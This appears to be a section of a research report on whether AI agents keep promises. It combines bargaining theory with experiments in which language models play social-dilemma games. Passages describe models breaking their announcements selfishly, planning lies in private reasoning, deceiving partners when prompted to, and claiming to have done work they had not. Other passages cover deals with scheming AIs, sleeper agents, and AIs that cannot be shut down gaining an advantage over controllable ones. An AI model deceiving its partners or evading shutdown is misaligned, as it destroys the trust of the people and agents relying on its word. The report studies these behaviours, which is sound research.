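Fearon suggests that the growing side might avoid a war by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. In past centuries, a European country that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. The group could likewise give the newcomer a share of each new batch of processors, or accept a limit on its own growth that the newcomer can check.

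But such concessions can cause the same problem if they themselves shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Goldstein points out that agreeing to an off-switch likewise weakens an AI in any later negotiation. A newcomer that gives a group processors in exchange for a promise should consider whether the group could use them against it.

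The model assumes that no one can enforce agreements. This is roughly true for powerful countries but much less true for the weather-service builder, because the promisee can take its owner to court. The assumption fits promises that fall due after the promiser has become too powerful for any court, owner or rival to make it keep them.

### The case that a powerful AI won't keep its word

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a young AI that humans could still shut down. The AI offers them a large share of the universe's resources if they let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The supplement advises them to refuse.

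The supplement argues that the AI probably won't care about keeping promises for its own sake. People do care, to a degree, and it attributes this to an evolutionary shortcut. A good reputation brings benefits in the distant future, and a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than an instinct to be honest only when honesty is useful. AI training works differently and probably won't lead to the same shortcut. Training an AI on examples of kept promises might produce some odd goal that resembles promise-keeping only in the situations the training covered.

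Once an AI becomes superintelligent, it won't have a practical reason to keep its promises, because nobody will be able to punish it. People have often broken promises in similar conditions. For example, European settlers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

A young AI may make a promise sincerely, and the supplement accepts that weaker AIs might keep their deals, especially if their developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But it describes the mature AI as a different person, who may feel no more bound by the promise than most adults feel by what they promised at age four.

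Even if some young AIs could bind their mature selves, humans couldn't tell which ones. The supplement compares humans to a used-car dealer's customers. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will often have to decline to buy, so even honest dealers lose sales. Some dealers will also be honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else, and in the supplement's view, an AI would treat humans like the customers who aren't mechanics.

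Another AI might understand the promiser well enough to judge its promises, even if a human can't. *If Anyone Builds It* says that two superintelligences able to read and understand each other's minds could make deals that hold, so its argument is mainly about promises to humans. But the rest of that argument also applies when the promisee is an AI. A promiser with no sense of honour won't develop one just because it is dealing with another AI, and it has nothing to fear from any promisee it has surpassed in power.

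A more capable promisee is better able to tell good promisers from bad. It also has to predict what the promiser will become, which is harder than reading the code the promiser runs today. Two equally capable AIs that improve at the same pace have the best chance of doing this. A newcomer dealing with a group that is about to become a thousand times more capable is in much the same position as the humans.

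Leskelä thinks early AI systems might be poor at making credible commitments despite being superhuman in other ways. Later ones might redesign themselves to be easier for others to understand, so that they can make more deals. If that is right, AIs will be worst at checking promises when their relative power is changing fastest.

### Choosing a policy, or a goal, that includes the promise

Rose breaks her promise because she considers tomorrow's choice on its own, when she already has Bill's cap. Some decision theorists think a rational agent should choose a general policy and stick to it, even when an act the policy requires leaves the agent worse off. Under updateless decision theory, for example, an agent follows the policy it would have picked before learning how things turned out. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), treats a resolution to follow this theory as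 a commitment in itself.

A policy of keeping her word is better for Rose only if Bill can tell which policy she has. Suppose he judges it correctly with probability *a*, and hands over his cap only if he thinks she is honest. The honest policy gets her 2 if he judges correctly and 1 if he doesn't, for an average of 1 + *a*. The dishonest policy gets her 3 if he is fooled and 1 if he isn't, for an average of 3 − 2*a*. The honest policy is at least as good if *a* is two thirds or more.

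If Bill can only guess, *a* is one half, and Rose averages 2 by being dishonest and 1.5 by being honest. If Rose chooses policies, she would therefore be honest only with agents who can detect dishonesty, like the car dealer who is honest only with mechanics. Bill also needs to know that Rose will still choose policies this way tomorrow, after any retraining.

An agent could instead change its goals so that it wants to keep the promise. If Rose came to value keeping her word at more than 1 cap, she would send her cap even if Bill could no longer read her. An agent would also tend to keep this goal when it modifies itself, because a later self without it would do less to achieve it.

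Reay suggests something similar for promises that have to outlast the group. Humans might one day replace the group with a single AI that they can prove is friendly to them. They might not mind if it also inherited a few quirks from the group's earlier deals, such as a mild preference for making paperclips.

Clippy would have to check that the fondness existed and was strong enough. The goal would also have to be specific enough that the AI couldn't satisfy it by making a few microscopic paperclips.

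Developers now use a document called a model spec to describe how they want a model to behave. DiGiovanni suggests that agents could make partial commitments by putting norms for fair bargaining into a spec that others can audit, or by handing their later decisions to a successor trained to bargain in a particular way. The promisee could read the spec but would still need evidence that the training had worked.

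### Merging instead of promising

Two AIs may be able to merge instead of relying on later promises. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Merging saves some of what trading companies spend on bargaining and enforcing contracts, but a merged company has to spend more on making sure its managers serve the owners' interests.

AIs might be able to merge without that extra burden. They would build a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, then transfer all their information and property to it. A successor whose goal was to maximize the total for Bill and Rose, for example, would swap their caps. Each founder has to check the new AI only during its construction, which Dai thinks is much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

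Two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gave cases where rational AIs would refuse to merge in this way. In one example, one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither values any smaller share. Suppose a merged AI would have a 99% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 98% chance if it pursued staples. If it weights the two goals equally, it will always choose paperclips, so the staple AI won't agree to merge.

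Two founding AIs, one with the goal of making paperclips and the other staples, might agree to toss a coin, giving each about a 49% chance of achieving its goal. But if the coin favoured staples, a successor that maximised the average of the two goals would ignore the result and make paperclips anyway. The founders would have to build a successor that follows the result, even though following it is irrational under standard decision theory.

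Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each of them, and the dollar it costs to try a combination is worth 2. Separately, both would try, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, value an attempt at 1.35 and not try. The same kind of disagreement is why Critch's robot had to change how much weight it gave each owner's wishes.

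The handover is also risky. If the paperclip AI transfers its factories first, the staple AI could keep its own. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that two superintelligences could supervise the successor's construction together and give it power gradually, so that neither ever has much to gain by backing out. Any mistake they make about the successor's goals may be permanent, because they will have no power left to correct it.

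As Leskelä notes, this kind of merger suits agents whose goals are written as a compact formula, and current training methods don't produce such agents. Two AIs without such formulas could still bargain over a model spec and then train a successor on it together, as in one of DiGiovanni's examples. They would then have to trust the training, and the successor would no longer be easy to verify.

### The people behind the agents

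Merging could also change who controls the AIs. Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, points out that an AI that humans can shut down or change seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't allow this, because the humans would either lose control of their AI's share of the merged AI or gain control of the other's. Dai worries that this will put AIs that stay under human control at a disadvantage against those that don't.

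Ordinary promises have the same weakness, because an owner can override a payment, retrain the agent or shut it down. Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that the weather-service company will replace its agent and ignore the old agent's promises. A promise due in a year then has about a 66% chance of surviving, however honest the agent is. The recipient would be better off with a contract signed by the company, which would still bind it after the agent was replaced.

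In Reay's scenario, the owner is humanity. As the group becomes more powerful, people come under pressure to decide its future while they still can. They might let it design a successor and hand over everything, or write the successor themselves with the group's advice. They might also end the experiment and switch off the network. A promise of paperclips could survive if a successor inherited it, but it would be worthless if humans switched off the network.

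Reay notes that a firm, predictable plan should make newcomers discount the group's promises less. But information alone doesn't raise the average value of a promise. Suppose a promise is worth 100 if humans honour the group's debts and nothing if they don't. A newcomer who thinks both equally likely values the promise at 50. Once humans announce their plan, the value becomes either 100 or 0, which still averages 50.

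A predictable plan helps mainly because the group can design its promises around it. If humans will switch the network off in five years, the group can promise to deliver in four. A cautious newcomer also no longer needs to ask for extra to make up for the uncertainty. And if humans want the group to win over newcomers with smaller promises, they can choose a plan under which the group's promises are still kept, which would double the value of the promise in this example.

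The drawback is that a firm plan could keep humans from intervening if the group turned out to be dangerous. They could keep the right to switch the group off at any time and separately promise to pay its debts from whatever resources remained, but the newcomer would then have to decide whether to believe them.

### Developers that bind themselves to honesty

AIs have good reason to doubt what people tell them, because researchers routinely test models with made-up situations and a developer controls most of what its models see and remember. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses deals between humans and AIs whose goals conflict with human goals. One of its conditions for such deals is that the AI trusts people, at least a little, not to construct elaborate lies around them. Without that trust, people would have to make unreasonably high offers. For example, if an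 AI thinks only one offer in ten is real, and it loses 5 units by accepting any offer, real or not, it should accept only if promised more than 50 units.

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that AI companies stop deceiving models about the kinds of deals the companies may later want to offer sincerely, such as paying an AI to reveal that its goals differ from theirs. Companies could also choose an "honesty string", text that they would show to a model only alongside true statements, and block users from entering it.

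The post also suggests compensating AIs that harm their own interests by helping people, especially if someone deceived them. An AI that believed this could act almost as if every offer were genuine. The company would have to save the model, and ideally its prompts, to work out later what it owed. Later compensation wouldn't help an AI that cares only about the next year, and the company couldn't afford to compensate an AI for giving up a good chance of taking over the world.

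Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. Only a few administrators could use its honesty tags. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would publish a report each quarter. The policy would exempt text used in a model's initial training, which might include online discussions of the tags, and some safety tests on models the company had trained not to trust the tags. The draft leaves open which commitments are firm and how the company could change them, both of which would matter to a cautious AI deciding whether to rely on the policy.

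AIs can also look at researchers' record of keeping promises to AIs, which is mixed. Redwood Research describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal for revealing that it disagreed with its training. He kept the main commitments, although the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. In an earlier experiment on "sleeper agents" (models with hidden harmful behaviour), the researchers presented a model with a similar situation and didn't follow through even when it confessed.

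A model can learn about its developer's record of keeping promises only from information that reaches it, and Forethought's draft acknowledges that developers have in some way selected everything their models have seen. This makes it hard for a model to estimate independently what its developer's promises are worth, because the developer could leave every broken promise out of the training data. The draft forbids the company to remove evidence of violations, but a model that distrusts the company will also doubt that it follows this rule.

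A developer can't fake everything, because a model needs a fairly accurate picture of the world to be useful. If a company commits itself publicly, thousands of people may discuss the commitment online, and a capable model might be able to tell that the discussions are real. The company could also let the model search the internet, though Redwood Research notes that a determined deceiver could keep pausing the model and forging whatever pages it requested. Cryptographic signatures don't easily solve this problem. As far as the post's author knows, a language model can't check one without an external tool, which the developer could tamper with.

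How serious this problem is depends on who developed the two agents. If the agent building the weather service and the agent with the spare processor hours come from rival developers, the builder has no say in what the other agent learned in training. The promisee can then estimate the promise's value independently of the builder, though not of its own developer. If the same company made both agents, it could have trained the promisee on glowing reports of the builder's reliability. The promisee could guard against this by asking another developer's model for a second estimate, provided it can reach that model without going through its own developer.

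## Experiments on whether language models keep promises that nothing enforces

Rose might send her cap because she promised to, even though she would be better off keeping it. Bill can't work out how likely that is from game theory. But if Rose is a language model, researchers can put her in the same situation thousands of times, with no contract or collateral to enforce her promise, and count how often she keeps it.

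### Announcements that the researchers assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six games. One is the diner's dilemma, in which a group has agreed to split a restaurant bill equally. The cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, and the expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. In a group of five, each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. Yet a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $3.80 whatever the others order, because they pay most of the extra cost. Like the cap game, this is a social dilemma, since each player gains by defecting but all would be better off if all cooperated.

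| Game | Choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Everyone splits the bill equally |
| El Farol bar | Go out or stay at home | Going out earns $10 if fewer than half go, and loses $5 otherwise |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get nothing; the rest get $1 each if anyone volunteers and lose $5 each if nobody does |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Agents keep their catch, but all get nothing if the total exceeds 3 fish per agent |
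| Public goods | Give 0 to 5 tokens to a pool | The pool grows by half and everyone shares it equally |
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 5 | $3 times the group's lowest effort, minus $2 times the agent's own |

In each test, Shi and colleagues gave a model the goal of maximising its payout, told it what it and the others in its group of three to five had publicly announced, and asked for its "actual action". They assigned every possible announcement in turn, rather than letting the model make its own, so that all the models would face the same temptations.

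On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often (68.2%) and Qwen3-30B least often (29.4%).

This result is less damning than it sounds, because the design alone produces a high rate of broken promises. Each announcement came up equally often, so a model that ignored its own announcement would contradict it half the time in the games with two options and five sixths of the time in the games with six. That averages 66.7%, exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. Even a model that always gave all five tokens to the public pool would count as breaking its word five times out of six. The announcements seem to have influenced most of the models, but only weakly.

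A model also has little reason to keep to an announcement that someone else wrote for it. Shi and colleagues think models that depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own too.

### Breaches that help and breaches that hurt

An agent can break its announcement without harming anyone. In the weakest-link game, suppose one agent has announced an effort of 1 and the others have announced 4. If it keeps its word, it earns $1 and each of the others loses $5. If it raises its effort to 4 to match theirs, everyone earns $4.

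Shi and colleagues therefore sort breaches by who gains, assuming that the other agents do as they announced. The last column gives how often the models committed each kind of breach when the announcements made it possible:

| Kind of breach | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
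| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | No better off | 19.3% |

A promisee should worry most about selfish breaches, and the models differed widely in how often they committed them. In the diner's dilemma, five of the nine (GPT-5 and its two smaller versions, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B) ordered the expensive dish every time they had announced the cheap one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about three quarters of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did so only about a quarter of the time, but it also ordered the cheap dish whenever it had announced the expensive one. Because it mostly ordered the cheap dish whatever it had announced, a promisee could have predicted its order better from its usual behavior than from its announcements.

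Qwen3-30B kept its promises in every public goods scenario, giving the number of tokens it had announced although giving fewer would always have increased its payoff. Other results look more like confusion. In the El Farol game with three or four agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did the opposite of what it had announced, which left it worse off in half the cases.

Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches and rate how far it acknowledged them. In 54%, the reasoning either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging that the model was departing from it. The paper's figures show that such breaches were a majority for only four of the nine models, although it describes this as the pattern for most of them. The share ranges from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes acknowledged its breaches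 openly, and justified one by noting that the rules contained "no enforcement mechanism for announcements".

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention breaking its word, that is weak evidence that the model was unaware of doing so. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and OpenAI filters the reasoning its models show to outsiders. The records are also imperfect. In one published example, Qwen3-30B argued for sticking to its announced catch of 0 fish, but the paper lists its action as catching 5. Still, a promisee that could read a promiser's reasoning shouldn't be very reassured to find no plan to cheat.

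### Promises the models made themselves

In a later study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for 10 rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made their announcements in turn and chose their actions after seeing all the announcements. Afterwards they learned what the others had done, rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and saw their own ratings again before the next round. The study covers about 126,000 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round).

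In groups made up of a single model, the agents broke their own announcements this often:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

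None of the three models shows a consistent level of honesty. Suppose the agent with the spare processor hours knows only that the weather-service builder runs on GPT-5.2. Going by this table, the chance that the builder keeps its promise could be anywhere from 3% to 85%. If the promised tenth of the profit is worth 125 hours when paid, the promise is worth between 4 and 106 hours, so the agent can't tell whether it is worth giving up 80 hours for.

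*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found far fewer broken promises in another experiment, where agents decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to a group. A Qwen model broke 13.3% of the 143 explicit promises it made, about ten times the rate of any other model. When the agents couldn't talk, the same model contributed nothing. Some versions of the game included enforcement or wages, so the low rates may partly reflect those incentives.

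Most of the breaches in *When Agents Lie* were planned. Across the 18 combinations of model and game in the table, the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement in about four out of five breaches. GPT-5.2 planned nearly all its breaches in the diner's dilemma but only 4.5% of those in the volunteer's dilemma, where it usually changed course after seeing the announcements.

When an agent makes a promise it plans to break, evidence of the plan already exists, and an inspector might find it. But an agent that will change its mind later can't warn anyone when it makes the promise, however frank it is. Some agents also planned to mislead the others but then did what they had announced, as Claude did in 22% of agent-rounds in the El Farol game.

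The plans are only what the models wrote when asked, and may not reflect how they reached their decisions. The prompt also had separate questions about what they would do and what they would say, which could have suggested that the two might differ.

### Honest announcements of selfish choices

In the first round of the diner's dilemma, every Claude agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. The breach rate fell from 100% to 6% in the second round and was between 12% and 28% for most of the rest of the game. It fell because the agents had mostly stopped promising to order the cheap dish. They kept earning about $2 a round, which is what they get when everyone orders the expensive dish, but their average trust in each other rose from 1 to almost 3.

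GPT-5.2 changed similarly in the public goods game. Its breach rate fell from 97% to 5%, while the agents' earnings settled at about 5 tokens each, the amount they get if nobody contributes. Claude's breach rate fell from 100% to 8%, and its earnings rose from 5 tokens to 6.07, out of a possible 7.5. Both models became more honest, but a promisee would have gained more by dealing with Claude.

Repetition could in theory have given selfish agents a reason to order the cheap dish. A diner earns $6.80 in a round by cheating alone, $3 when everyone cooperates and $2 when everyone orders the expensive dish. If all five diners would switch to the expensive dish for good after anyone cheated, cooperation would be worthwhile as long as the chance of another round was at least (6.8 − 3)/(6.8 − 2), or about 79%. The prompts didn't include the number of rounds, so the agents couldn't have worked out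 whether cheating would earn them more.

Llama's agents did the reverse of Claude's. They announced the expensive dish and then almost always ordered the cheap one, breaking 98.4% of their announcements. They earned an average of $2.99 each, almost the highest average the five could reach. Although the breaches did no harm, the agents gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, where 1 means that the other agent will definitely defect or lie. A promisee that chose partners by counting their broken promises would therefore have avoided this group, even though it was the best one to join.

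GPT-5.2 broke nearly as many announcements in the diner's dilemma as Llama did, but the ones GPT-5.2 broke were broken in a harmful way. After watching a few rounds, a promisee could have predicted either model's orders almost perfectly without using its announcements.

Announcements were most useful in the weakest-link game. Claude's agents never broke one, and all of them chose the maximum effort of 5 in every round. Self-interest was enough reason to do this, because an agent that expects the others to choose 5 earns most by choosing 5 itself. As Farrell and Rabin would expect, cheap talk works well when nobody has a reason to lie. Claude's perfect record is therefore weak evidence of whether it would keep a promise when it could earn more by breaking it.

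### When agents read announcements differently

In practice, an agent will often receive promises from a different model than its own, and Shi and colleagues tested this by mixing models in the same group. Llama did very badly in these groups. In the diner's dilemma, a Llama agent that announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.82 a round, while they earned $2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62 each.

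The paper's explanation is that Llama took announcements as commitments and the other two models didn't. When the others announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, and then helped pay for their expensive ones. Llama did worse with more information. When it announced last, after hearing from everyone else, it earned only $0.23 among GPT agents and lost $0.10 a round among Claude agents. The gap lasted all 10 rounds, even though every agent could see after each round what the others had actually ordered.

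Part of the loss may come from a general tendency to cooperate, because Llama's agents also ordered the cheap dish in their own groups, where they were all announcing the expensive one. When *two* Llama agents joined three GPT agents, they earned $2.85 a round more than the GPT agents did. The paper does not explain this result. The losses also depended on the game, and in the public goods game the gap never exceeded 0.45 tokens.

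Neither GPT nor Claude exploited the other. Both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but by the fourth round both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust scores rose to about 4 out of 5, while every player kept earning $2.

A promisee therefore needs to know what a promiser means by "I will" before it can estimate anything else. Two companies could settle this by giving their agents the same explicit rule about whether announcements are binding. Shi and colleagues leave testing such instructions to later work, and they warn against treating their rates as estimates of how often deployed systems deceive one another.

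### Messages between agents that can retaliate

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), two copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, played a prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds, which gave them longer to build trust. They could send each other a one-sentence message every round. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. The game reversed 10% of moves at random, so a player couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

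The prompt gave the chance of another round as 70%. Without the random reversals, cooperation could be worthwhile for a selfish player whenever that chance exceeded (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 50%. Nobody enforced the agents' promises, but each agent could punish the other for breaking them.

The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. The neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, and the benevolent ones broke none. The deceptive agents broke 84%, but they had been told in their prompt that they were self-interested and might consider misleading their opponent, so they were roughly following it. Two sentences in a prompt that the other player never saw were enough to turn a model that almost always kept its promises into one that rarely did. To judge whether a promiser will keep its word, a promisee therefore needs to know the promiser's instructions as well as which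 model it runs on.

Honest messages were useful because they let agents explain themselves. After both players had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 22% of the time if it could exchange messages and 9% of the time if it couldn't. Lying lowered an agent's score in this game because partners stopped cooperating with a liar. A deceptive agent earned 1.69 points a round against a neutral one, while two neutral agents earned 2.33 each.

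Lying did benefit the liar in a second game, in which four agents each chose whether to harvest apples or clean up the pollution that stops apples from growing. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 apples a round, while the others earned 1.38 each. When the agents could not exchange messages, it earned 3.76 and the others earned 2.14 each. The deceptive agent had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The others could not clean up for one another without also benefiting the liar. A promisee is much safer if it can stop cooperating with a particular partner, as Bill can with Rose.

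Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for signs of dishonesty inside the model. A simple classifier that counted words in the deceptive agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at identifying planned lies. A classifier that read the network's internal activations perfectly separated the promises an agent meant to keep from those it meant to break. However, the researchers took the reading just as the agent declared its move, which would usually be too late for a promisee. The agents also meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises in the test, so the classifier had few honest examples to recognise.

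### Promises an agent has no means of keeping

In all these games, agents make promises about moves they will make almost immediately, the prompt states the payoffs, and the winnings are a few imaginary dollars, tokens or apples. By contrast, the weather-service builder's promise falls due in a year, and nobody can tell the promisee what it will be worth. Tang and colleagues do study promises of later action, such as reminders and callbacks, but they test only whether an agent is able to keep them.

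Without tools, the small models failed 45.9% of the time. Most of these failures were promises they couldn't keep, but in 8.7% of replies a model claimed to have done something it hadn't. The models failed most often, 82% of the time, when asked to remember something for the next conversation.

Giving the models a scheduling tool cut the failure rate to 14.8%. However, in 7.6% of cases where a promise required the tool, the model made the promise and never used the tool. A promisee should therefore check not only the promiser's list of tools but also the record showing that the promiser scheduled the job.

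The role an agent plays affects what it promises. When the models acted as a general assistant without tools, 1.3% of their promises were that somebody else would act. When they played a customer support agent for a utility company, the share was 27.3%, with promises such as that a colleague would call back. These models evidently do not follow Burgess's rule that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another.

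Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the models plainly when they run and what they remember cut the failure rate to 25% for models without tools, but made no difference for models with a scheduler. Strict instructions never to promise anything they hadn't arranged lowered the rate much further, but models with a scheduler then declined more reminders that they could have set. A separate program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite the bad ones worked best. It cut failures by 42.5 percentage points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, where wrongful refusals rose by only 0.8 points. A promisee could run a similar check on the promises it receives and ask the promiser to restate any that fail.

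Compared with human annotators, the checker somewhat overcounted empty promises, because it tended to include honest refusals and requests for clarification. After allowing for this, Tang and colleagues estimated that the failure rate without tools was at least 31.5%.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the frontier model in the study, made no false claims of completed work in 5,860 replies, though it also graded those replies itself. When it had no tools, it usually said that it couldn't do the task or explained how the user could. More capable models may simply be more accurate about what they can do. That wouldn't necessarily make them more likely to keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them, and in the games with assigned announcements, GPT-5 broke its word more than twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3-30B.

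GPT-6.1 Sol is also the newest model in any of these experiments, and it didn't play the games. A promisee dealing with a newer model can't assume that the rates for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 still apply, but it could run the games again with the newer model. Shi and colleagues estimate that their 126,000 agent-rounds cost about $1,685 in total, which is cheap compared with the loss from a large deal that goes wrong. But this test would have the same limits as any other simulation of the promiser.

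## Experiments with binding contracts, mediators and readable strategies

When nothing enforces Rose's promise, Bill can only judge it by her habits. Other experiments give AI agents a device that makes cooperation in their interest, or let them read each other's strategies before acting. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all support cooperation in theory, then ran the first experiment to compare several devices.

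The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash without it. They told each of the six to maximise its own points and collected over 50,000 decisions.

One of the four games is the cap game, with the same payoffs but anonymous labels. The public goods game has the same rules as before, except that three players each have 1 unit to keep or contribute. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. If they don't, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put another $4 into a business that quadruples its money, while the business decides whether to share the proceeds equally.

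Without any device, the five newer entrants defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods. The table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

| Device | Cap game | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
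| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simpler records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts did better overall mainly because of their results in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, which is the closest of the four to the processor deal, repetition alone did better. So a promisee that expects to deal with the same partner many times may not gain much from a contract, but one that must rely on several partners at once probably will.

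### One contract, from proposal to play

In each game with contracts, every player first proposed a contract that set a payment for each possible action. The players then voted on the proposals, decided whether to sign the winning one, and played the game.

The paper prints a sample ballot with two proposals. Suppose the ballot is for the cap game. Bill proposes that anyone who gives a cap pays the other player 6, and anyone who keeps one receives 11. Rose proposes that anyone who gives a cap receives 5, and anyone who keeps one pays 8.

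Bill's contract is a bad idea because it rewards keeping. A player who keeps a cap while the other gives would end up with 3 + 11 + 6 = 20, so both would keep, the payments would cancel out, and each would get 1. Under Rose's contract, the same player would end up with 3 − 8 − 5 = −10, so both would give and get 2 each. Bill and Rose should both vote for her contract, and Bill may well do so, because players can approve as many proposals as they like. The proposal with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random.

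The contract takes effect only if both sign it. They then choose whether to give their caps, and the game's software adds the payments to their scores.

The models were fairly good at writing contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made cooperating each player's best choice whatever the others did, and in the cap game 81% did. The trust game was harder because the business gains 10 by refusing to share, so the contract has to shift the payoffs by more than 10 in favour of sharing. Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time and the other models' between 50% and 67%. One good proposal was often enough, though, because the other players usually recognised it and voted for it.

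A contract can raise the players' total payoff and still leave one of its signers worse off. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the scale across the four games, which was possible only because other players were paying it. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 units, less than the 1 unit it would have got if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

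Mediation used the same proposal and voting steps, but players didn't sign anything. Each player then chose whether to let the winning mediator move for it. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often chose not to, even when delegating was clearly best. GPT-4o sometimes correctly concluded that delegating was best, but then chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

### When better-scoring models spread

Mistakes like these lower the averages and also put the models that make them at a disadvantage. Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. They started with equal numbers of each model and let the better-scoring ones become more common over 1,000 steps.

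The average rose to 0.99 under repetition and to almost exactly 1 under mediation and contracts. With no device, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because the most cooperative model, GPT-4o, was also the one the others exploited. (The researchers couldn't do this calculation for reputation, where all the models played in one pool.)

This calculation reuses the scores from the original games and changes only how often each pair of models meets, so no model learned anything. It still suggests that competition between models would strengthen cooperation under these devices, which is encouraging for a promisee. Most of the models' written reasoning appealed to their own payoffs, so they seem to have cooperated out of self-interest. If so, a promisee could rely on a selfish partner while the device lasted, but should expect the cooperation to stop if somebody removed it.

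### Why public records helped so little

Reputation should have deterred defection. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the records went back three rounds. A defector in the cap game would gain 1, but if every partner who saw the defection refused to cooperate, the defector would lose on average about 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 over the next three rounds.

But in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Geminis defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round, before anyone had a record. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner whose last move was a defection. Anyone who punished a cheat therefore looked like a cheat to the next partner, as Rose did after she refused to give Charlie her cap. A few early defections could spread through the whole group this way.

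Good behaviour didn't earn much either. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, but this may just reflect cooperation declining over time, since only first-round partners lacked a record. More worryingly, the records didn't stop free-riders from coming out ahead. In the public goods game with the simpler records, Qwen3-30B earned the most, at 1.22 units, while the two Gemini models earned 1.01, barely more than if everyone had defected.

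The fuller records were meant to solve the problem of justified punishment by including what a partner's earlier partners had done, but they made results worse in all four games. They were long and heavily nested, so the models may have struggled to read them. When the researchers cut the fuller records in the cap game from three rounds to two, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.54.

With the simpler records, lowering the chance of another round from 90% to 70% raised the cap game's score from 0.32 to 0.54. In theory this should have weakened cooperation, since an agent that cheated had less to lose in later rounds. The models don't seem to have weighed their reputations as the theory assumes.

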